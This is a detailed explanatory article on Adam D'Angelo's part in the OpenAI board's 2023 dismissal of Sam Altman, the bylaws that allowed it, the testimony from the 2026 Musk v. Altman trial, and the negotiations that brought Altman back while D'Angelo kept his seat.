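# Adam D'Angelo and the OpenAI board: the vote to remove Sam Altman, the return, and the years after

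## Who is Adam D'Angelo, and how could four directors dismiss OpenAI's chief executive?

Adam D'Angelo (born 1984) is an American technology entrepreneur. He was Facebook's first chief technology officer, co-founded the question-and-answer website Quora in 2009, and has been a director of OpenAI, the developer of the chatbot ChatGPT, since 2018. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI announced that its board had dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. D'Angelo was one of the four directors who made that decision. When Altman returned five days later, D'Angelo was the only one of the four who kept a board seat.

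Much of the evidence about the removal became public only in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in Oakland, California. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the organisation's charitable mission to enrich insiders. The trial made public internal emails, signed documents and sworn testimony, some of it from directors who had voted to remove Altman.

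### From Facebook to OpenAI's board

D'Angelo went to Phillips Exeter Academy, a boarding school in New Hampshire, where he and his classmate Mark Zuckerberg worked on a program that suggested music to users. He then studied computer science at the California Institute of Technology and competed in international programming contests. In 2004, while still a student, he built BuddyZoo, a website where people could upload their contact lists from AOL's messaging service. The site compared the lists and drew graphs of who knew whom. He was Facebook's chief technology officer from 2006 to 2008.

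In June 2009 he and Charlie Cheever, another former Facebook engineer, founded Quora. D'Angelo put $20 million of his own money into the company's $50 million funding round in 2012. He was its chief executive until November 2026. He was also an early investor in Asana, which makes software for managing work, and sits on its board. When he joined OpenAI's board, he had spent most of a decade in a different job, running a company that depended on outside investors.

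Musk resigned in February 2018, opening a seat on the board. Two months later Shivon Zilis, Musk's chief of staff and later an OpenAI director, emailed him that D'Angelo was set to take his place. Her email is among the exhibits in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). D'Angelo joined that year. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who would also vote to remove Altman, joined in November 2018.

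Both were independent directors, meaning that OpenAI did not employ them, and neither held equity in the company. They could still have business interests elsewhere, and D'Angelo acquired a relevant one in December 2022, when Quora launched Poe, which gives users access to chatbots from several companies.

### A board that answered to a mission

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its certificate of incorporation, filed with California's attorney general in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), dedicated its property to charitable purposes and ruled out private gain. The corporation had no stock, so it had no shareholders who could vote the directors out.

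Donations did not cover the computing power that the research needed, so the board set up a company that could take investors' money while remaining under the nonprofit. OpenAI announced the company in March 2019 and later described its terms in a response to Musk's suit (OpenAI, 2025). The company had to pursue the nonprofit's mission, and the nonprofit's board controlled it. Investors and employees could share in the profits up to a fixed cap, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. By 2023, the nonprofit controlled a managing company, which controlled OpenAI Global, LLC, the business in which Microsoft held a minority stake.

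OpenAI was open with investors about how little the arrangement gave them. A draft of the terms that Altman sent Musk in August 2018, now a trial exhibit, advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". It also said that the directors' fiduciary duties, their legal obligation to put someone else's interests first, "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit, not to the Limited Partners", meaning the investors. Five years later, Microsoft had committed $13 billion and still had no vote on who ran the company. Three days after the announcement, Confino (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that the board could dismiss the chief executive without asking Microsoft or anyone else.

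David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that directors of a nonprofit owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission. They oversee the officers, who handle daily management, and one of their most important tasks is to choose and evaluate the chief executive. If they decide that the chief executive is not advancing the mission, Schizer said, it is appropriate to dismiss him. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, so his opinions on OpenAI's conduct call for some caution. But this part of his testimony was a general account of nonprofit practice, and according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), OpenAI's lawyer instead challenged his knowledge of AI and his ability to value the company's technology.

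McCauley's testimony, which the jury saw on video the same day, pointed to a weakness in the arrangement. She said she had joined "cautiously optimistic" about an organisation whose structure would help it to resist pressure from investors. That structure also required the organisation's leaders to keep the board informed. The independent directors had nearly complete legal power over the chief executive, but they had other work (D'Angelo was running Quora) and relied on Altman and his staff for much of what they knew, so their ability to use that power well depended largely on what he told them.

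### Why four votes were enough

OpenAI had nine directors at the start of 2023. Three left during the year: Zilis, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Nobody had replaced them by November. Musk's 2024 complaint, republished by HackerNoon (2024), names the six who remained. Four of them signed the document that ended Altman's employment, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026), an account of the trial evidence.

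| Director | Position in November 2023 | Signed the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | No |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chairman of the board | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Independent director; chief executive of Quora | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Independent director; technology entrepreneur | Yes |
| Helen Toner | Independent director; Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Yes |

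Four people could do this without warning the other two because of a detail in the nonprofit's bylaws, which took effect in January 2016 and are part of the same California filing. Under the bylaws, every director was automatically also a "member" of the corporation, and there were no other members. Each director therefore held two positions, with different rules for each.

Acting as directors, they could make a decision in two ways. They could hold a meeting, but every director had to have at least 48 hours' notice by telephone or electronic message, and longer by post. That would have given Altman and Brockman two days to prepare. Or they could decide without a meeting, but every director, including Altman, had to consent in writing.

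The directors had more freedom when they acted as members. Only the members could elect or remove a director, and they could remove one at any time, with or without cause. They could do this in writing, without a meeting or prior notice, as long as the number who signed would have been enough to pass the motion at a meeting where every member was present and voting.

Removing Altman required a majority of the six-member board, which meant four directors. The bylaws did not exclude a director facing removal from the count, so Altman and Brockman still counted towards the six even though nobody asked for their votes. The four who signed were Sutskever, an OpenAI employee and one of its founders, and the three independent directors, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. If D'Angelo or any of the others had refused, the remaining three would have been exactly half the board and could not have removed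 anybody.

The departure of three directors earlier in the year also helped make the dismissal possible. A majority took five votes when the board had nine members, and still took five when it had eight. Four votes became enough when the second director left and the board fell to seven. The third departure didn't change that number, but it removed someone who might have added a fifth signature or warned Altman.

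The four worked apart from the other two. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct. He testified in the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that he sent it to the independent directors rather than the whole board because he was having the discussions with them.

Removing Altman from the board did not by itself end his job as chief executive. The chief executive is an officer, and removing an officer was a decision for the directors, who could act without a meeting only if all of them agreed. Under the bylaws, the four could first use their powers as members to remove both Altman and Brockman from the board, leaving themselves as the only directors and able to act unanimously. This order of events is an inference from the text of the rules, but it would explain why Brockman had to lose his board seat even though the directors wanted him to stay on as president.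 It also fits Field's description of the termination document, which all four signed.

The 2016 bylaws limit the board to seven directors, but OpenAI began 2023 with nine, so the members must have amended at least that clause. The majority rule seems to have survived. Schizer compared the old and new rules for the trial and concluded that a simple majority of the nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive until October 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). A WIRED article that AIPressRoom reposted also counted Sutskever and the three independent directors as the necessary majority, but it relied on the original bylaws and so does not show what had changed since. WIRED concluded that the board had arguably functioned as intended.

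OpenAI has since made its chief executive harder to dismiss, and doing so now takes two-thirds of the for-profit company's directors who are not employees, according to the same analysis. The nonprofit keeps a less direct form of control because its board alone appoints the for-profit's directors and can also remove them, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign that followed the restructuring.

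### The vote and the announcement

The four directors had decided to remove Altman by Thursday 16 November 2023, the day before the date usually given for his removal. Field reports that they signed the document on the 16th, and that it also named Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the same date for the vote. Altman spent part of that Thursday on stage at a summit of Asia-Pacific business leaders in San Francisco (photograph in O'Brien, 2023).

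Altman heard the news on a video call on Friday, minutes before the public did. He testified under oath in 2026 that he was completely shocked, and that he warned the directors that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos. "If this is the decision, this is a terrible way to execute it," he recalled telling them, as Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom. He said they replied that it was too late to stop. This account relies on his own memory of a conversation that went badly for him.

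OpenAI (2023) announced in its blog post that afternoon that Altman would leave both his job and the board, and that Murati would take over while the directors looked for a permanent successor. Brockman was to give up the chairmanship but stay at the company, reporting to the new chief executive, but he resigned within hours.

The board explained its reasons in two sentences. It said it had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the directors in carrying out their responsibilities. It therefore no longer had confidence in his ability to lead OpenAI. The rest of the post covered Murati's qualifications, the directors' thanks to Altman, and the nonprofit's history and mission.

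The charge makes sense in light of McCauley's later testimony. A board that depends on its chief executive for information cannot supervise him if it does not trust what he says, and the directors did not have to show that Altman had broken a law or lost money. But they did not identify any statement he had made or withheld, or describe what their review involved, so employees and investors could not judge how serious the lapses were.

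On Saturday Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the decision stemmed from a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board", not from "malfeasance" or anything to do with the company's finances, business, safety, security or privacy practices. Lightcap was not a director and was trying to reassure anxious staff, so his memo is weak evidence of the four directors' reasons. It did discourage the more dramatic theories and made the board's complaint sound less serious. That evening Oreskovic (2023), in *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*, still described the cause of the dismissal as unclear.

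On Sunday the board said more bluntly, in a statement that Field quotes, that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined its ability to supervise the company. It still gave no example. D'Angelo had not publicly explained his vote by then, and Friday's announcement named him only in the list of directors who remained.

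## Why did D'Angelo vote to remove Altman?

The most direct evidence of D'Angelo's part in the decision comes from Ilya Sutskever's 1 October 2025 deposition in Musk's lawsuit. One of Musk's lawyers, Steven Molo, asked Sutskever which independent director had requested his memo on Altman. "It was most likely Adam D'Angelo," Sutskever said. He could not remember the date or exact wording of the request, but he recalled being asked whether he had screenshots.

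Moments later, Sutskever was less specific. He said he had been discussing Altman with the independent directors, and that "either Adam or the three of them together" had then asked him to collect supporting screenshots, but he did not remember which. D'Angelo asked for evidence in both versions, but Sutskever's memory is too uncertain to show that D'Angelo was leading the other two.

Sutskever had told the three directors what he thought of Altman before he sent them the memo, and he testified that they were concerned. D'Angelo heard a serious accusation from OpenAI's chief scientist and, alone or with the others, asked for documents to support it. A careful director would do that, but so would someone who had already decided to dismiss Altman.

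### The Sutskever memo

Sutskever opened the memo by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He said he wanted the directors to know about this behaviour and thought they should dismiss Altman for it. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but it had not seemed feasible until several directors left and the board's majority was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam".

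Ilya Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". As a result, Altman had no chance to point out mistakes in the memo.

In the same deposition, OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, questioned Sutskever about how much of the memo he had known first-hand. Most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati. One section accused Altman of lying to her about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about a safety review for the GPT-4 Turbo model. The Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to examine risky models before release, would have done the review. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had supported or opposed it. "In hindsight,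 I realize that I didn't know it," he said.

The memo also said that Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever got this from Murati, who got it from Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He had also named several colleagues for the directors to consider interviewing, but he did not know whether anyone had interviewed them and did not recall discussing it with the other directors. He had not spoken to these colleagues himself because, he said, it did not occur to him.

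These are serious weaknesses in a document that accused a chief executive of lying, but they do not make the accusations false. Sutskever said he had not since learned any facts that changed his view. Murati later supported part of the memo under oath, testifying that Altman had undermined her ability to do her job and had pitted executives against each other, as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the trial. Her testimony is better evidence than Sutskever's retelling, but it does not independently confirm the memo, because she was his main source. She also said that the directors "had not followed a process that could be trusted", and she had wanted Altman back.

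Sutskever made a similar criticism, calling the process "rushed" and blaming the board's inexperience "in board matters". He did not say which directors he meant. The description fits D'Angelo poorly because he had been on OpenAI's board for five years and had run Quora for fourteen. If the directors should have checked the memo more carefully, he was as well placed as any of them to realize that.

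Toner testified that the directors had not let Altman or Brockman give their side of the story or looked at either man's personnel file (Field and Lopatto, 2026). She said they also had not consulted Microsoft, other investors or customers.

There is little reason to doubt these concessions, because they mostly concern what Sutskever had failed to check and they reflect badly on him. He did have a financial reason to protect OpenAI when he made them. He still held a stake in the company, its value had risen since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

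### The reasons Toner and McCauley gave

Helen Toner gave her first long account of the removal in May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. In her best-known example, she said the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter. She rejected the theory that a technical breakthrough had frightened the directors into acting.

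Toner also said that Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation for each incident, but that after years of this "all four of us who fired him" concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). This is the clearest statement by anyone in the group about what D'Angelo thought. The directors' distrust may also help to explain why they did not ask Altman to answer the memo.

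One dispute was over a paper that Toner published with co-authors in October 2023. It compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its rival Anthropic. Altman told her the paper concerned him because the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI. Sutskever also disapproved. He thought that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing Toner or asking her to leave.

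Toner said Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board. At the trial, the jury heard that Altman had told Sutskever that another director wanted Toner to resign, and that this director denied saying so. The directors could check a claim like this by asking each other, but they could not check most of the memo that way.

The jury watched Toner's video deposition on 6 and 7 May 2026. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her as saying, "A phrase we used was 'a pattern of behavior,' so no one single cause." She named Altman's lack of candour and his resistance to oversight. According to an excerpt in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she also cited complaints from two members of his inner management team about how he managed people and manipulated the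 board's processes.

Some of her examples concerned safety. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* (2026) reported her saying that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. She had learned that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. In November 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review, she said, and Altman told the directors that it did not need one. Sutskever later admitted that he had only second-hand knowledge about this model. Toner's charge, by contrast, concerned something Altman had said to the board on which she sat.

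Toner also testified that Altman had not been fully open about his interest in OpenAI's startup fund, which invests in young AI companies. Field and Lopatto, summarising the video as it played, described this as the primary reason for the removal. That is hard to reconcile with Toner's statement that there was no single cause.

Tasha McCauley's evidence was similar to Toner's. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said the board's "buckets of concerns" were resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. She said Altman's behaviour had led to "repeated crisis events" and that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". They were also hearing that others at OpenAI had begun to copy his dishonesty. She worried about whether the nonprofit board was really supervising the company at a time when the stakes for safety were about to rise.

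Both women usually said "we", but not every example they gave tells us about D'Angelo.

| Reason | Who gave it | What connects it to D'Angelo |
|---|---|---|
| The directors could not trust what Altman told them | Toner and McCauley | Toner said all four who voted had reached this view |
| Altman resisted the board's oversight | Toner and McCauley | Both described it as a concern of the board |
| Senior managers complained about Altman | Toner and McCauley | He received Sutskever's memo and probably asked for it |
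| The board had no warning of ChatGPT's release | Toner | Shivon Zilis, then a director, said the whole board had objected |
| OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review | Toner | He received the memo, which discussed the review |
| Altman tried to push Toner off the board | Toner | Nothing specific |
| Altman was not open about the startup fund | Toner | Nothing specific |
| Other staff copied Altman's dishonesty | McCauley | She said the board was hearing about it |

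D'Angelo had probably lost trust in Altman. Toner said he had, and it matches the public explanation that the board gave while he was one of its four remaining members. He probably shared the complaint about ChatGPT too. Zilis testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the release, and D'Angelo was a director at the time. She was speaking loosely, since Altman and Brockman were also directors, and she has four children with Musk, whose lawyers called her to testify. Even if she was right, an objection in late 2022 does not explain a vote a year later. There is no good evidence of how much the safety reviews, the startup fund or the treatment of Toner mattered to D'Angelo.

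Altman denied being dishonest. He told the jury that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He had already written of "real misunderstandings" with members of the board in November 2023. Both sides agree that the directors lacked accurate information about some things, but they disagree about whether Altman intended that.

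On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations, so it did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable mission. Musk's lawyers used Altman's removal as evidence of Altman's character and of how OpenAI treated its nonprofit board, but the removal was not one of Musk's claims. The verdict therefore does not show whether the four directors were right to remove Altman.

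The trial also produced no known testimony from D'Angelo. In January 2026 the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of many depositions. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) lists depositions from the other three directors who voted for the removal, and from Altman, Brockman, Murati and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, but not from D'Angelo. Press accounts of the trial describe evidence from Sutskever, Toner and McCauley, but none from him. Heath's list is not exhaustive, so D'Angelo may have given a deposition that remains sealed, but for now all the public sworn evidence about his reasons comes from other people.

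### Did Quora's interests affect his vote?

The main rival explanation is that D'Angelo was protecting his own company, Quora. Its product Poe offers other companies' chatbots and lets people create their own. On 6 November 2023, eleven days before the board announced the removal, OpenAI introduced custom chatbots, versions of ChatGPT that users can adapt to a particular purpose. OpenAI was now competing with Poe while D'Angelo sat on OpenAI's board.

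The news article *Sam Altman Returns as OpenAI CEO With (Mostly) New Board of Directors* (2023) mentioned questions about whether Poe gave D'Angelo a conflict of interest. It plainly did, because he owed his loyalty to OpenAI's mission as a director but had reason, as chief executive of Quora, to want OpenAI to leave room for Poe. The timing made the conflict look more suspicious, and because the board explained so little, it was natural to look for a private motive.

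The talks about firing Altman had probably begun before OpenAI announced its custom chatbots, which makes the timing less suggestive. Toner said that when Altman reacted to her October paper, the directors were "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him". She also said the process began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns, and Sutskever had wanted Altman out for at least a year. The theory could still be right, because a director might have known about the product before the public did, and Sutskever could not say when D'Angelo asked for the screenshots. But the date also has an innocent explanation, because OpenAI launched GPT-4 Turbo at the same event, and Toner said its release added to her concerns about Altman.

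The other three votes are also hard to explain with the Poe theory. Toner and McCauley had no known stake in Quora. Sutskever had a financial reason not to remove Altman, since he held vested OpenAI shares worth $4 billion at the time, according to Heath. All three had their own reasons, and those they gave under oath largely agree. OpenAI also attributed the removal to a loss of trust when it summarised the WilmerHale review in March 2024. This evidence doesn't reveal D'Angelo's private motives, but the board's decision can be explained without the Poe theory.

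It is not clear that removing Altman would have helped Quora. Murati, the interim chief executive, already ran OpenAI's technology, and the board mentioned no change to OpenAI's products in its announcement. Quora was also a large customer of OpenAI, and a crisis at OpenAI could have disrupted a service that Poe relied on. D'Angelo's business interests therefore gave him a reason for caution as well as a reason to want a weaker competitor.

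Altman gave OpenAI's response to the conflict in a post on X on the evening of 29 November 2023. He wrote that D'Angelo had always been "very clear with me and the Board about the potential conflict", had recused himself when appropriate, and had offered to leave the board if the others ever thought it necessary (Altman, 2023). He added that OpenAI had found it helpful to have a customer on its board. Altman's letter to staff of the same date, which OpenAI published, does not mention Quora or Poe, though it is sometimes remembered as containing this defense.

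The post was generous to a man who had voted to dismiss Altman twelve days earlier. If Altman had believed that Poe was behind the vote, he had every reason to say so, but he also had reasons to avoid a dispute. He was returning as chief executive, D'Angelo was one of only three directors on the new board, and OpenAI needed to reassure its staff and customers. The post is good evidence that D'Angelo had disclosed the conflict, since Altman was in a position to know, but it is weaker evidence about D'Angelo's motives.

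Altman also did not say in the post which decisions D'Angelo had recused himself from, or whether any of them concerned custom chatbots. Directors had recused themselves in other cases. When the board considered buying energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested, both men disclosed their interests and did not vote, according to Zilis. Recusal is less clearly warranted when choosing a chief executive than when considering a contract with a director's own company, because the choice affects everything OpenAI does and affects Quora only indirectly. If D'Angelo had recused himself, the vote to remove Altman would also have failed, since the other three votes were not enough.

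## How did Altman return, and why did D'Angelo keep his seat?

Less than a day after the board announced Altman's dismissal, D'Angelo and another director phoned him to ask for help. The fullest account of what D'Angelo did over the next four days is the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a reprint of a New York Times reconstruction from December 2023. The reporters interviewed more than 25 people, most of them unnamed. They describe what D'Angelo realised after a phone call woke him before dawn, so he or someone he confided in probably talked to them. Texts and testimony from the 2026 trial support parts of their account.

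### The first talks

Nadella phoned D'Angelo that Friday and asked whether Altman had done anything nefarious. D'Angelo said no, but spoke only in generalities. Nadella testified in 2026 that he never got a specific explanation beyond the public statement, according to the technology news site GeekWire.

About 15 OpenAI executives joined a call with the directors, who said that Altman had lied to the board but that they could not elaborate for legal reasons. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said it could not be the directors' duty to let the company die. Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. The executives demanded that the directors resign that night and threatened to leave if they refused.

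D'Angelo and McCauley called Altman just before 8 a.m. on Saturday 18 November and asked him to help stabilise the company. Customers were considering other suppliers, and Google was trying to hire OpenAI's best people. A trial exhibit supports the timing of the call. According to a GeekWire article on the court filings, Nadella texted Altman at 7:42 that morning to ask if he was free, and Altman replied that he was on a board call.

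On Saturday the directors began to consider taking Altman back if new directors who could control him joined the board. They supported choosing Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, who quickly won everyone's approval and helped the two sides negotiate. They also looked for another interim chief executive in case the talks failed. Murati had joined Altman's supporters at his house and told the board she could no longer do the job.

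Altman also had the option of joining Microsoft. Nadella had suggested it, and by that evening the company's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ him and anyone who followed. Altman could now leave without giving up his work or his team, so the directors had less to offer him.

### The impasse over the board

On Sunday Altman and his allies gave the directors until 10 a.m. to resign. D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley instead spent the day in meetings, which they joined from home. *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* (Chang, Ludlow and colleagues, 2023) reported from unnamed sources that the directors had agreed in principle to step down but were refusing to do so officially while they vetted successors. They had a good reason to wait, because resigning would end their say over the new board.

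Altman's side suggested people including Penny Pritzker, a former US commerce secretary, and Diane Greene, a co-founder of the software company VMware. The two sides could not agree on the names. They also argued about whether Altman should get his board seat back and whether a law firm should review his leadership.

D'Angelo seems to have been looking for a compromise. Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", but that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work. The text is one of 78 that Altman and Murati exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning, which Field describes from the trial exhibits. This is only Altman's account, but Altman wrote it during the talks, before either man knew how they would end.

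Murati, still interim chief executive, was trying to bring Altman back herself. Press reports at the time said she planned to rehire him and Brockman and was discussing it with D'Angelo. In the texts, Altman asked her whether D'Angelo knew about the rehiring, and she said yes. The exchange shows that she was acting with D'Angelo's knowledge, but not that he approved.

The board then turned to its fallback and named Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive in Murati's place. Murati told Altman that things looked "very bad" and that the directors had taken her through their reasons why he could not have the job. Altman asked why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". Most likely, they had wanted him back under a board he did not control, and he had not accepted that. None of these accounts describes how D'Angelo voted on Shear.

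Shear had called for slower and safer AI development, but in a post quoted by Fortune (2023), he wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. He added that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models.

### The employees' letter and Sutskever's change of side

Just before midnight on Sunday, Nadella announced that Microsoft was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new research lab, and invited other OpenAI employees to join them. Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of hiring OpenAI's staff at roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they had yet to receive. He said that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that losing them to a competitor would have been worse.

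At 4:30 a.m. on Monday 20 November, a frightened employee phoned D'Angelo and told him the company would collapse unless he left the board within 30 minutes, and D'Angelo hung up.

That morning the directors received a letter from most of the staff, who called on them to resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman, and said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft. The employees complained that the directors had jeopardised OpenAI's work by the way they removed Altman, and had then acted against the company's interests by replacing Murati. Murati was the first name on the letter, and about 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees eventually signed, although published counts differ slightly.

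Altman knew about the letter before the board received it. In the overnight texts, he asked Murati whether it was time to send it, and she replied that it "wouldn't matter" because the directors did not care if everyone quit. The employees also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Their threat to quit was still serious, because Microsoft had offered them jobs and the directors could not run OpenAI without its researchers.

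Murati said at a San Francisco conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (凤凰网科技, 2026). She was defending her own conduct, but the number of signatures supports her claim.

Sutskever's signature was the most surprising. On Sunday night Brockman's wife, Anna, cried and begged him to reconsider, but he did not change his mind. By Monday morning he had signed the letter, and he wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Murati told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that the board seemed close to resigning now that Sutskever had signed. Sutskever later voted for Altman's return, according to ABC7 News.

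When Sutskever switched sides, he broke up the majority that had removed Altman, but this did not give Altman control of the board. Only four directors were left, so a majority now required three votes, and D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley still had three. Altman's side therefore needed at least two of them to agree to any new board, and D'Angelo could not have handed over control with only Sutskever's help.

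Both sides had reason to settle. Altman could have taken most of OpenAI's staff to Microsoft, but he would have left OpenAI itself behind. The three directors would have kept legal control of the company but lost most of its staff.

### How they chose the new directors

D'Angelo and Altman broke the impasse by talking directly. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, they spoke on Tuesday 21 November, and D'Angelo suggested Larry Summers, a Harvard professor and former US Treasury secretary. Altman liked the idea. Summers then spoke with both men, Nadella and others, who questioned him about AI and management. He said he wanted to be sure he could act as a broker.

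Altman was also consulting Microsoft, in a text thread that the jury saw in 2026. On Tuesday he told Nadella and Scott that a five-member board looked "reasonably positive". Nadella asked whether the plan was "still" Summers, another candidate and "you three", so Summers's name must have come up earlier. The phrase "you three" suggests Nadella expected Altman to have a seat. Altman confirmed Summers but said the other places were undecided.

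Microsoft's executives discussed about a dozen other candidates. Scott gave Greene, whom Altman's side had suggested on Sunday, a "strong, strong no". Nadella also opposed William "Bing" Gordon, a former Amazon director. He acknowledged in court that he had objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. His own suggestions included Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board later.

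Musk's lawyers argued that these messages showed how much influence Microsoft had over a nonprofit board on which it had no seat. Nadella replied that the board could have ignored his suggestions and that Altman had started the discussions. He also denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. Nadella was right about Microsoft's formal powers, but his offer to hire the staff had made the threat against the directors credible, and Altman was unlikely to propose someone Microsoft had firmly rejected.

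When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of his candidates had a background in safety, Nadella said he did not think safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to make sure OpenAI did not "blow up". The old directors had wanted people who could control Altman. Both sides could accept Summers, an experienced outsider, although he was not an expert in AI safety.

Later in the thread Altman proposed a smaller board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat, and Taylor would handle the investigation into his dismissal. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought this was too risky. He warned, "Your future would be decided by Larry," and called Summers "so mercurial". Altman replied that he would accept the arrangement, writing "it's bullshit but i want to save this".

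Smith's warning suggests that he expected Taylor to support Altman and D'Angelo to oppose him. Summers would decide Altman's future only if the other two disagreed, and D'Angelo had already voted to dismiss Altman.

Both sides had given up something since Sunday, and by late Tuesday they had a deal. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" early on Wednesday 22 November.

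| Issue | Altman's side on Sunday | The directors on Sunday | The agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old directors | They should resign | They would go once the two sides agreed on successors | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever leave; D'Angelo stays |
| New directors | Pritzker, Greene and others | People who could control Altman | Taylor as chair, and Summers |
| Altman's board seat | He should get it back | They resisted this | No seat at first for Altman or Brockman |
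| Review of Altman's conduct | They resisted a law firm's review | They wanted one | An independent investigation |

Altman won the most important point, since he got his job back and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. But the directors also got much of what they had asked for. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* agreed with the common view that the directors had handled the dismissal terribly, but argued that they had still succeeded in putting a new governance structure in place. That is a fair judgement of the terms, since the executives had demanded on Friday night that every director resign, but on Tuesday Altman accepted an investigation and a board that still included D'Angelo.

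### Why D'Angelo was the one who stayed

The trial exhibits show that Altman accepted D'Angelo staying on the board, but not who first suggested it or why. Explanations for why he stayed are based partly on those documents and partly on what unnamed people told reporters.

The departing directors had wanted new members who could control Altman, according to the newspaper's mostly unnamed sources. Neither Taylor nor Summers had been on the board when it lost trust in him. By keeping D'Angelo, the departing directors kept someone on the board who knew their reasons and could press for a proper investigation. Smith's warning is the strongest evidence from a named source that D'Angelo's vote looked like a real check on Altman, although Smith worked for Microsoft and was not speaking for the directors.

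If one of the four was to stay, D'Angelo was also the easiest for Altman to accept. During his dispute with Toner, Altman had said that McCauley wanted Toner gone, according to people with knowledge of the conversations. McCauley called this "absolutely false", and an OpenAI spokesperson said Altman remembered the conversations very differently. Whoever was right, Altman would have found it hard to work with either woman after such a dispute. Sutskever had written the memo against Altman and then changed sides, so neither camp had much reason to rely on him.

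D'Angelo had stayed in contact with Altman throughout. He made the first call on Saturday, looked for a compromise on Sunday and suggested Summers on Tuesday. Altman's text about the "configuration" is direct evidence of the search for a compromise, but the evidence for the call and the Summers suggestion is mainly the newspaper's account. A summary of a Bloomberg profile, Best of AI's *OpenAI Director Who Helped Oust Altman Now Key Player in Startup's Future* (2023), likewise calls him a crucial figure in the talks. It adds that he and Altman spent Thanksgiving together, but that was the day after OpenAI announced the agreement, too late to explain the deal.

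Continuity is a weaker explanation for D'Angelo staying. He had been on OpenAI's board for five years, and his experience would have helped the two new directors. But the old directors could have elected their successors, briefed them and then all resigned. Experience alone also does not explain why D'Angelo stayed instead of McCauley, who had joined the same year.

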